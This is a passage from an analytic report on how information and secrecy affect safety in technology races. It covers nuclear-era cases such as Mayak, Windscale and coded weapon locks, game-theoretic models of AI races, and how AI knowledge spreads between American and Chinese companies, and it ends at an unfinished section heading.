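In summer 1942 Edward Teller had raised a much larger danger. An atomic bomb would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth, perhaps hot enough to fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that risk. Hans Bethe said he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer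 Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, and soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full argument in 1946, in a report since released by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, but the electrons in it radiate energy away, and the surrounding air is too transparent to trap the radiation. The physicists compared the two rates:

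safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

The fire can spread only if this factor falls below 1. The report deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone expected. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6, which it reached only at around a hundred billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tons of bomb material, while the Trinity device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

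Ord objects that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review and that the scientists had a reason to want a reassuring answer. He points to the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, which was three times as powerful as predicted because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. The comparison is imperfect, because the Bravo designers left out a reaction, whereas the ignition calculation overstated the reactions it considered. But the Bravo error makes it harder to trust that a small group would have noticed if air could burn in some other way. Ord suggests that a second team could have studied the problem independently, which would have taken a few physicists some weeks.

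Haste does not seem to have weakened this check much, because the first calculations were quick. Secrecy weakened it by limiting who could look for mistakes, and also kept the answer from other countries. If Teller had been right, a German bomb would have destroyed the world as surely as an American one, so the United States would have had a strong reason to warn its enemy. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg could not tell him for certain whether a nuclear reaction would stay under control.

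### Plutonium at Mayak

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, in the southern Urals. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* dates the start of Mayak's first reactor to June 1948 and its first weapons-grade plutonium to February 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August. Plutonium was the bottleneck, so a month lost at Mayak could delay the whole programme by a month.

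In January 1949 corrosion forced the operators to shut the reactor down and empty it. The country had no uranium to replace the damaged fuel, so instead of discarding it, workers pulled it out and sorted it for reuse, with Kurchatov himself taking part. The workers received heavy doses of radiation.

Mayak workers received an average of about 200 milligrays or more of external radiation a year until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. A milligray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and the limit for radiation workers today is normally about 20 a year. Some workers accumulated 10,000 over their careers, which would almost always be fatal if received at once. Workers inhaled the most plutonium between 1949 and 1958, when they had no personal breathing protection. Cancers of the lung, liver and bone became more common as the dose rose,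 according to studies cited in *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers*. Mayak also poured liquid waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from.

*Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* notes that Soviet plutonium workers' exposures were high particularly while the technology was still under development. Inexperience does not fully explain this, because workers at the American plutonium plant at Hanford received far smaller doses on average, even though it had started earlier, during a war and with less knowledge to draw on. The race for the first bomb does not fully explain it either, because doses stayed high for years after the first Soviet test in August 1949. Rivalry created the deadlines, but the Soviet political system let managers meet them by exposing workers to more radiation, because managers faced severe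 punishment for missing a deadline and no independent regulator could punish them for the exposures.

In September 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, and the tank exploded. The Soviet government concealed the accident. The CIA learned of it within a few years and also kept quiet, so most Western scientists first heard of it in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist. Engineers in other countries that stored similar waste could have used the lesson much sooner.

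American ignorance about Soviet plutonium production led to a smaller release in the United States. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately processed fuel that was still highly radioactive and let about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine escape, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plants from a distance.

### The fire at Windscale

Britain made its plutonium in two graphite reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Neutrons in such a reactor knock carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy. If many of them slip back at once, the graphite heats up suddenly. Graphite can store up to 2.7 megajoules per kilogram, according to *Using defects to store energy in materials*, enough to heat it by more than a thousand degrees.

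The operators dealt with this by occasionally warming the reactor so that the energy came out gradually. They began one of these releases on 7 October 1957. Part of the graphite seemed not to be responding, so they heated it again the next day. But their thermometers were placed for normal running and missed the hottest parts during the release. By 10 October the reactor was on fire.

The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. Officials destroyed about a month's milk from 200 square miles of farmland. *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant increase in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed as children. Filters at the top of the chimneys kept the release from being worse. John Cockcroft, who directed British atomic research, had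 insisted on them when the chimneys were already partly built, though some engineers thought them a waste of time. So even a hurried programme sometimes added safety measures when someone senior demanded them.

Windscale was under pressure because Britain wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop it. The reactor was making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in these weapons, as well as plutonium, and the extra work reduced its safety margins. Britain was not about to overtake anyone, so the hurry came more from the prospect of a ban than from competition with a rival. Inexperience mattered at least as much as haste. British engineers first learned that Wigner energy could be released suddenly when it happened unexpectedly in 1952. They had little access to American experience at Hanford, though it would have helped only partly, because Hanford cooled its reactors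 with water and Windscale used air. The organization that ran Windscale also judged its safety.

Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report on the fire secret because he feared it would spoil his attempt to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government released it in 1988.

### Apollo 8

In August 1968 George Low, a manager at NASA, proposed sending the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon. The crew had been due to test the lunar lander in Earth orbit, but the lander was late. The CIA was also reporting that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon.

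The new plan was risky. The Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, never with a crew. On the second flight it shook violently, two engines stopped early and another failed to restart. The crew would also have no lander, so they would depend on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit. In 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion only because they could use their lander as a lifeboat.

NASA still took precautions. Engineers worked on the rocket's faults, and managers waited for Apollo 7 to test the spacecraft with a crew in October before giving final approval for Apollo 8 to fly to the Moon. Apollo 8 arrived on Christmas Eve. The Soviet Union had sent an uncrewed craft around the Moon and back in September, but another lost cabin pressure and crashed in November, and the Soviets never sent a crew to the Moon.

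Rivalry probably made the plan easier to approve, but the lander's delay and President Kennedy's promise to land on the Moon by 1970 would have been reasons to change the schedule anyway. Public scrutiny, which Mayak's managers did not face, may also have restrained NASA. After a fire on the ground killed three astronauts in January 1967, the agency spent more than a year and a half redesigning the spacecraft before it flew another crew.

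### What the United States did with its monopoly

The period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, is the clearest test of what a leader does with a comfortable lead. American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in 1953, so they expected the lead to last longer than it did.

The government used much of that time to make more and better bombs. The stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to declassified figures. Tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved designs that used scarce plutonium and uranium more efficiently. The slow start was due more to disorder than to restraint, since many scientists had gone home and the plutonium reactors were having technical problems.

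Talks on international control of nuclear technology were deadlocked by 1948. The American plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The American lead gave the United States time to negotiate, but the Americans did not want to give up that lead early, and it gave Stalin a reason to avoid any freeze while he was behind.

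Weapon safety was better in one important respect, because the nuclear core of an early bomb was a separate part that crews could leave out until shortly before use. With the core out, a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the cores. This protection was strong, but it came more from the design of early bombs and a political argument about civilian control than from any programme of safety research.

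Los Alamos itself was still careless. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core, setting off a burst of radiation that killed him. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to keep two pieces of metal apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he too died from the radiation. By then the war had been over for nine months, and no rival was close to building a bomb. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's death.

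### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on aircraft and missiles that its allies operated. American soldiers guarded them, but sometimes only one guard stood between an allied pilot and an armed bomb. A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock, inside or attached to the weapon, that stops whoever holds the weapon from arming it without a code that a higher headquarters can keep.

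In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things such a lock might do. It could stop a deranged person, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available equipment would help greatly against a deranged person and discourage unauthorized use by troops. It could not ensure that a stolen weapon would be useless, because a thief with enough time might bypass the lock unless the weapon destroyed itself.

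The equipment was simple. The better version was an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number, and some weapons would get only a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records Kennedy's decision to take the broadest of five options and fit locks to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, American as well as allied. Wiesner's memo estimated that the work would cost $23.4 million, a small price for the protection it offered, and be finished in August 1964. The need for locks had grown as the weapons spread, and the difficulty of making them had little to do with the delay from 1945 to 1962.

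### Giving a rival safer weapons

A lock on a Soviet bomb would also protect Americans, because an unauthorized launch could start a war. American officials therefore shared the general idea of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech. The speech revealed very little about how to build a bomb.

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States shared such technology in some cases and held it back in others. He compares four:

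| Recipient | Period | Safety technology | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

The usual explanations for not sharing safety technology are that leaders fear political criticism or do not want to help a rival's weapons programme. Ding adds that the type of technology also matters. An engineer who hears that a bomb can have a coded lock may be able to design one. A more advanced system sits deep inside the weapon, and fitting it safely takes tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries have to work together. Each side then risks revealing how its weapons work. The recipient may also worry that the donor has left a hidden way to disable its weapons. Scientists need to know one another for a long time before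 they can judge what is safe to discuss.

American and Russian weapons scientists built up that experience in the 1990s through visits and joint projects. Chinese and American laboratories had also begun to cooperate. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer "eager to learn". But this exchange was less developed than the Russian one, and it ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

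The comparison supports the argument, but four cases are too few to rule out a simpler explanation. Russia already had thousands of advanced warheads, so it had less to gain from a glimpse of American designs than China or Pakistan did. The United States may have shared more with Russia because a leak would have done less harm, and not only because the scientists trusted one another. The Soviet case also suggests that basic ideas are easy to share, but it is weaker evidence that sharing them changed Soviet practice, since Soviet engineers could have developed locks without the hint.

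Contacts of this kind are hard to restart once they lapse. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from the two countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL precedent to AI. It warns that technical help with safety could also advance Chinese capabilities, and suggests that risk management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects. In the nuclear cases, too, the most general knowledge was the easiest to share. The weakness of this approach is that general advice may not be what a rival's engineers lack.

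### Do safer weapons spread more freely?

A safety device can make people willing to do something they would otherwise consider too dangerous. For a given kind of accident:

total risk = risk per weapon × number of weapons deployed

If a lock cuts the risk per weapon to a tenth and the government then deploys twice as many weapons, the total risk still falls by four-fifths. If the lock only halves the risk per weapon, doubling the deployment cancels the gain.

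American weapons in Europe increased from roughly 3,000 in 1960 to about 7,000 by the end of the decade, while the locks were being installed. The locks probably made the increase easier to defend to a worried Congress. But the government had planned much of the expansion before Kennedy's decision, so the figures do not show that the locks caused it.

The change to sealed weapons is stronger evidence. From the late 1950s, new American bombs kept the core permanently inside, which made them faster to ready but removed the protection of storing the core separately. Designers compensated by arranging the explosives so that an accidental detonation at one point should not produce a nuclear explosion. This helped make it acceptable to keep bombers in the air with complete hydrogen bombs on board. Several of these bombers crashed. None of the crashes caused a nuclear explosion, but those in Spain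 in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. The Air Force ended the flights after the Greenland crash.

The same concern arises with Pakistan, which reportedly kept its warheads in separate parts in peacetime. With better locks, its generals might decide to store them assembled and closer to the troops. A donor could make its help conditional on the warheads staying disassembled, but it would have to inspect them to check, and Pakistan has good reason to keep their locations secret.

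## What formal models say about information and risk

Rivalry, inexperience, politics and luck all affected nuclear safety, so the history rarely shows the effect of information alone. Game theorists isolate that effect by inventing a race with a few simple rules and working out what rational competitors would do. They look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The results follow strictly from the rules, but they apply to a real race only to the extent that the rules describe it accurately.

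### Why a smaller gap means less safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that many later ones start from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

performance = x − s

The team with the best performance wins and puts its AI to use. The danger depends only on the winner's precautions:

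chance of disaster = 1 − the winner's s

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the gap between them is 0.3 and enmity is 0.9. If the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the laggard can overtake it by setting its own just below 0.2. That gives the laggard nearly a 20 per cent chance of a safe win, which is worth about 0.2. Staying behind is worth only 0.05, because the leader succeeds half the time and the laggard values that success at 0.1. So the laggard would overtake, and the leader has to cut its own safety to prevent this. The leader is secure once overtaking is worth no more to the laggard than losing:

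s − gap ≤ (1 − enmity) × s

The highest safety level that meets this condition is:

s = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.33, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If a leak halves the gap to 0.15, safety falls to 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises to 83 per cent. The laggard still loses, but the leader cuts corners because the laggard might do the same.

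A leak does no harm if the gap stays larger than the enmity. A leader whose gap shrinks from 1.2 to 1.0 was completely safe before the leak and remains so. Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the gap. Armstrong and colleagues define the gap as how much more safety the leader can choose than its rival before the rival draws level. The American atomic lead of 49 months therefore cannot go into the formula unless someone first works out how much extra safety a month's lead could allow.

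### What rivals know about each other

A stolen design narrows the gap between two rivals, while a stolen progress report only tells one of them how large the gap is. To study this kind of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum, which we can call the capability range. A wide range means that ability counts for more than cutting corners. They then compared three conditions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.9:

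| Capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

A race is safest when no team knows anything about where it stands, because none can then tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Complete ignorance poorly describes a race in which competitors regularly test their systems.

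When each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses:

s = x ÷ (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1

A team with a capability of 1.2 therefore sets its safety at 0.63. If it then learns that its rival is at 0.9, the gap is only 0.3 and the team cuts its safety to 0.33. If it learns that its rival is at 0.2, it can choose complete safety. Learning a rival's capability can therefore make a leader much more careful or much more reckless, depending on how close the rival is.

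On average, secrecy is safer when the capability range is wide. With secret capabilities, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. With public capabilities, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are close in capability. As the range widens, two teams become unlikely to be close, but even less likely to both be weak.

A leak can also bring a new competitor into the race. When capabilities are public and their range is 1.44, adding a third team raises the modelled chance of disaster from 49 to 61 per cent, because the top two of three teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone.

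### Adding luck

In this model the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized it for two states by letting luck play a part:

chance that A wins = e^(m × A's performance) ÷ (e^(m × A's performance) + e^(m × B's performance))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, chance alone determines the winner. A state ahead by 0.1 in performance wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 88 per cent if it is 20.

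Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because competitors then have reason to give up a lot of safety for a small gain in performance. They also found that whether secrecy makes a race safer or more dangerous can depend on how decisive the race is. In their main example, with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities were safer than secret ones below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

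Public knowledge of where rivals stand discourages states that are far behind but provokes states that are nearly level. When luck matters a great deal, level rivals gain little by cutting corners, so public knowledge does little harm. As luck matters less, a little extra performance matters most to level rivals, and they quickly give up safety. A weak state that doesn't know where its rival stands suspects that it is behind and cuts corners in most conditions, so secrecy stays fairly dangerous even when luck matters.

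Secrecy's advantage in this example is also limited. If the better performer always wins, the two risks are almost identical again, at 49 per cent. Secrecy therefore helps most in races where performance strongly affects who wins but luck still plays a part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which the danger depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. States then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version fits nuclear history better, since the accidents at Mayak and Windscale happened in programmes that were behind the leader.

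Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident people were about what it would take to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the work was secret and fast. The change fits the model, but the outbreak of war and Szilard's lobbying explain it at least as well. Publishing is also not a precaution against accidents, so the example provides little evidence about safety.

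### Four historical races

To illustrate the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by what the rivals knew and by how far the laggard was behind:

| What rivals knew | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own capability | Low risk: South African bomb | High risk: missile race |
| Everyone's capability | High risk: space race | Low risk: Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race fits the model poorly. The United States believed it was behind and built a thousand missiles, but risk in the model comes from taking too few precautions with a new technology, not from buying more of it. Khrushchev's boasts also misled American leaders, whereas players in the model cannot lie.

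The South African case fits the model worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the country assembled its first "thermonuclear" weapon in 1979, but South Africa's devices were fission bombs, a much simpler technology. The superpowers had thousands of weapons, including hydrogen bombs, so the gap was very large. If the case moves to the column for large gaps, the model predicts high risk, the opposite of what the table shows.

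The space race fits better. NASA accepted more danger on Apollo 8 partly because it could see a rival close behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, also fits the prediction that states far behind will not race. But many of those countries had other reasons to hold back, such as protection by an ally or fear of retaliation.

One case for each combination is too few to test the model, and the cases in the table do not vary in decisiveness. A proper test would compare a government's precautions before and after it suddenly learned the true gap. In September 1949, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, which meant the gap was much smaller than expected. The United States sped up its weapons work, but its new bombs kept their removable cores, an important safeguard, until the late 1950s.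 This gives little support to the idea that the leader in a race drops its precautions as soon as it learns that a rival is close.

### When helping a laggard lowers the risk

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the laggard affects the risk only by making the leader hurry. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), either state can use the technology at any time, so a laggard can itself cause the disaster.

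In the model, two states learn about a technology in three steps. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the third level of knowledge, the technology is safe and certain to work.

A laggard at level 1 has an unpleasant choice when its rival is at level 2. It will probably lose if it waits, but it can act now only by using something it barely understands. If it reaches level 2, it can use an equally powerful version with a level of understanding to spare. A leak that helps it catch up can therefore lower the risk to everyone. For suitable values of the other risks, this happens when:

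enmity × chance that the laggard's cruder version works > a threshold

If this product is lower, though not close to zero, the laggard prefers to wait, and a leak has the opposite effect because both the laggard and the leader find it worth using the technology once they are level. The most dangerous leak gives a hostile laggard enough ability to gamble but not enough understanding to do so safely.

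This result depends on how knowledge leaks. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state moving up a level learns both to build a stronger technology and to make its existing one safer. A thief who copies a finished design may get the stronger technology without the safety knowledge. Stafford and colleagues also warn that in a world without secrets, a leader would expect to lose its advantage soon and might take risks to use it before then.

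The Soviet bomb offers a rough check. The Soviet Union caught up with the basic atomic bomb in August 1949, but average radiation doses at Mayak stayed high until 1953. The harm fell mainly on Soviet workers and villagers, but Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. For several years, catching up does not seem to have made the programme more careful, though Soviet leaders may still have felt behind because the race had moved on to hydrogen bombs by then.

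In their model, safety research can also make disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, if each use of a state's most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, neither state uses it while one is ahead. If research cuts that risk to 16 per cent, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Large enough improvements in safety do make the race safer. Coded locks for nuclear weapons raised the same concern, because they could have encouraged governments to deploy more weapons.

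### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also share knowledge to get a rival to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states whose AI research brings steady benefits but occasionally causes an accident that hurts both. Any discovery might win the race. The leader offers to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one, provided the laggard stops its own research, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

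When the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has no need to pay. In one example, the deal works only at a gap of two discoveries, because the laggard refuses at one and the leader refuses at three or more. A leak could therefore make the deal possible by cutting the gap from three to two, or prevent it by cutting the gap from two to one.

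Sharing knowledge can persuade a laggard to stop racing when offering money would fail. If the leader pays with money, it keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens and the leader eventually stops paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

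Stafford and Trager checked whether the deal could survive cheating. In one version the laggard can do research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. The deal still works in some cases, for example when the final breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are very damaging. When the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. The deal may then collapse even if the leader is honest, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has found nothing new or is cheating.

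The historical example for this model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final treaty of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that the United States meant this as a trade. The treaty also differs from the model because the leaders already had the bomb. The most serious difficulty is that civilian nuclear help may bring a country closer to a weapon, as Fuhrmann's data on cooperation agreements suggest. Such a trade works only if the shared knowledge is valuable to the laggard but does not help it much with the dangerous technology.

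### Seeing a rival slow down

All these models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities. In two 2026 papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study whether rivals can see each other slow down, and make a stronger case for openness.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has progressed, and disappears once both have stopped. Beyond a certain point, each firm would like to stop if the other did too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms learn of a rival's decision slowly enough, a firm that stops alone gives up profit while its rival continues and the danger remains,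 so both may race until disaster is certain.

If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, quick detection means a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the chance of an early stop, though a larger one restores it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and firms can avoid all risk by keeping pace with it. But each firm sees its rival's new models only when the rival releases them, so a cheat can secretly build up a lead:

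hidden lead = delay before release × (full speed − speed of safety research)

If the safe pace is half of full speed and firms release their models a year after building them, a firm that cheats by going at full speed gains the equivalent of six months' work at that speed before anyone can respond. When the danger is moderate, firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay between building and release is below some limit. When the danger is very low, they race whatever the delay, and when it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace whatever the delay. Openness can therefore make restraint possible, but even with no secrets, both firms might race when the danger is low or moderate.

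In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor chooses only once. Nobody can reward a rival's restraint or punish its cheating, so information only shows who is ahead. In a longer race, competitors can also use information to respond to each other's behavior. Because information can have both effects, a government might reasonably want inspectors to confirm that a rival has slowed down without publishing exactly how advanced the rival's best system is.

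Two historical cases give some support to the argument that countries are more willing to stop when they can see whether a rival has stopped. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on a biological weapons treaty that had no inspections, and expanded its own programme. Eisenhower, by contrast, opened talks on a nuclear test ban once scientists told him that a ban could be verified. Neither case isolates the effect of monitoring, but cases like these could test the theory.

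### Warnings that reveal progress

A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI may want to warn the people who can defend against it. But a rival may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies this problem. (This is not the Ding who studied the sharing of nuclear locks.)

In Ding's main example, which uses invented numbers, 70 per cent of laboratories that find such a danger are at an advanced stage. The rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced. Advanced laboratories lose more when the rival speeds up, so they report only 18 per cent of the dangers they find, while the others report 28 per cent. Because of this difference, a warning implies a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced, rather than 70 per cent. At exactly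 60 per cent the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that the rival cannot see. It reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it is worth 0.25 less to the laboratory than a public warning. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if the rival speeds up. It will still warn publicly only if its expected loss is no more than 0.25, which sets how often the rival can react:

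0.25 ÷ 3 ≈ 8 per cent of public warnings

If the rival reacted more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel, and public warnings would no longer give the rival a reason to speed up. When both channels are open, advanced laboratories report 31 per cent of the dangers they find, instead of 18 per cent. Reporting then lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.16 percentage points, but this is more than six times the reduction before.

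Paying laboratories to warn the public is less reliable. A modest reward leads to more warnings and can lower the risk of an accident. A large reward also makes the rival speed up more often, and in the example with the highest reward the rival speeds up after every warning, so the risk rises.

The confidential channel helps only if it does not leak, and the history of nuclear secrecy gives reason to doubt that it would stay secret for long. Ding also assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about how good the system is, but Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, one of Ding's motivating examples, came with test results. The theory would be hard to check because researchers would need to know which dangers laboratories found but did not disclose. Ding therefore suggests comparing public warnings with confidential test records held by an oversight body.

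### How bad is losing, compared with a disaster?

The results of these models are very sensitive to enmity. An enmity of 0.9 means that losing to a rival that succeeds safely is nine-tenths as bad as a disaster. Some wartime leaders may have felt this way, but that value is hard to defend if the disaster could kill everyone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a disaster can be far worse than losing the race. Two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. The paper also finds that certainty about whether the technology can be built encourages racing. Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima fits this finding, although Hiroshima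 also showed him how much the bomb mattered.

The formula of Armstrong and colleagues can handle a worse disaster if we calculate enmity as:

enmity = loss if a rival wins safely ÷ loss from a disaster

Enmity is the loss from losing the race divided by the loss from a disaster, with both losses measured relative to winning safely. If a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, enmity is 0.1. A leak that cuts the gap from 0.3 to 0.15 then does not affect safety, because the smaller gap is still enough for the leader to take every precaution. With an enmity of 0.9, the same leak raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

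Historians cannot measure enmity, but they can look at what leaders said when they had to choose between risking disaster and letting a rival win. Arthur Compton recalled that he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk igniting the atmosphere, which puts his enmity below 1 even towards Nazi Germany during the war. But a leader who thinks an accident would be survivable will behave as if enmity were high.

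## How AI knowledge reaches competitors, and how large the lead is

In the formal models of races, the danger depends on the gap between the competitors and on what each knows about the other. Both are hard to establish for AI. American companies make the most capable AI models, and measurements from 2026 put Chinese companies between about two and nine months behind. Analysts disagree about how much of the Chinese progress depends on knowledge taken from American companies.

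### Papers and released weights

To use the method in a published paper, a competitor still needs chips, data and engineers who have trained large models before, so a paper helps most when the competitor is already close behind. A company gives away much more when it publishes a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights of such an *open-weight* model needs only enough chips to run it, and can also train it further. The weights alone don't show how the company trained the model.

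American and Chinese companies both gain knowledge this way. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models, even as American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying.

Released weights let anyone who can pay for the chips run a model about three months behind the best one on sale, without stealing anything. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a collection of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same level 93 days earlier. Access to Kimi's weights probably saves years for a country with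 no AI industry. It helps much less with building the next model, because the weights do not show how Moonshot trained this one.

### Departing staff and stolen files

Engineers who change employers take tacit knowledge with them, such as which training methods failed, much as Zippe and Khan did with centrifuges. *Algorithmic secrets*, unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply, can spread the same way because some are short enough to remember. The new employer still needs the chips and data to apply them.

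In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list espionage, returning staff, smuggled chips and distillation among the American sources of Chinese AI capability. They focus on distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it looks easier to fix than the others. It is very hard to say how many months departing staff or spies have saved competitors.

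How much time a thief gains by copying a model's weights depends on how soon the thief could have had an equal model anyway. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and the two models had about the same score. Stealing Fable 5.1 on its first day would have given a Chinese user that level of ability about two months early. Stealing an unreleased model could gain more time, and the thief could also study the model or build on it. Such a theft might stay hidden for years, as the spying at Los Alamos did, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that the weights are safe.

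### Distillation and the advisory of September 2026

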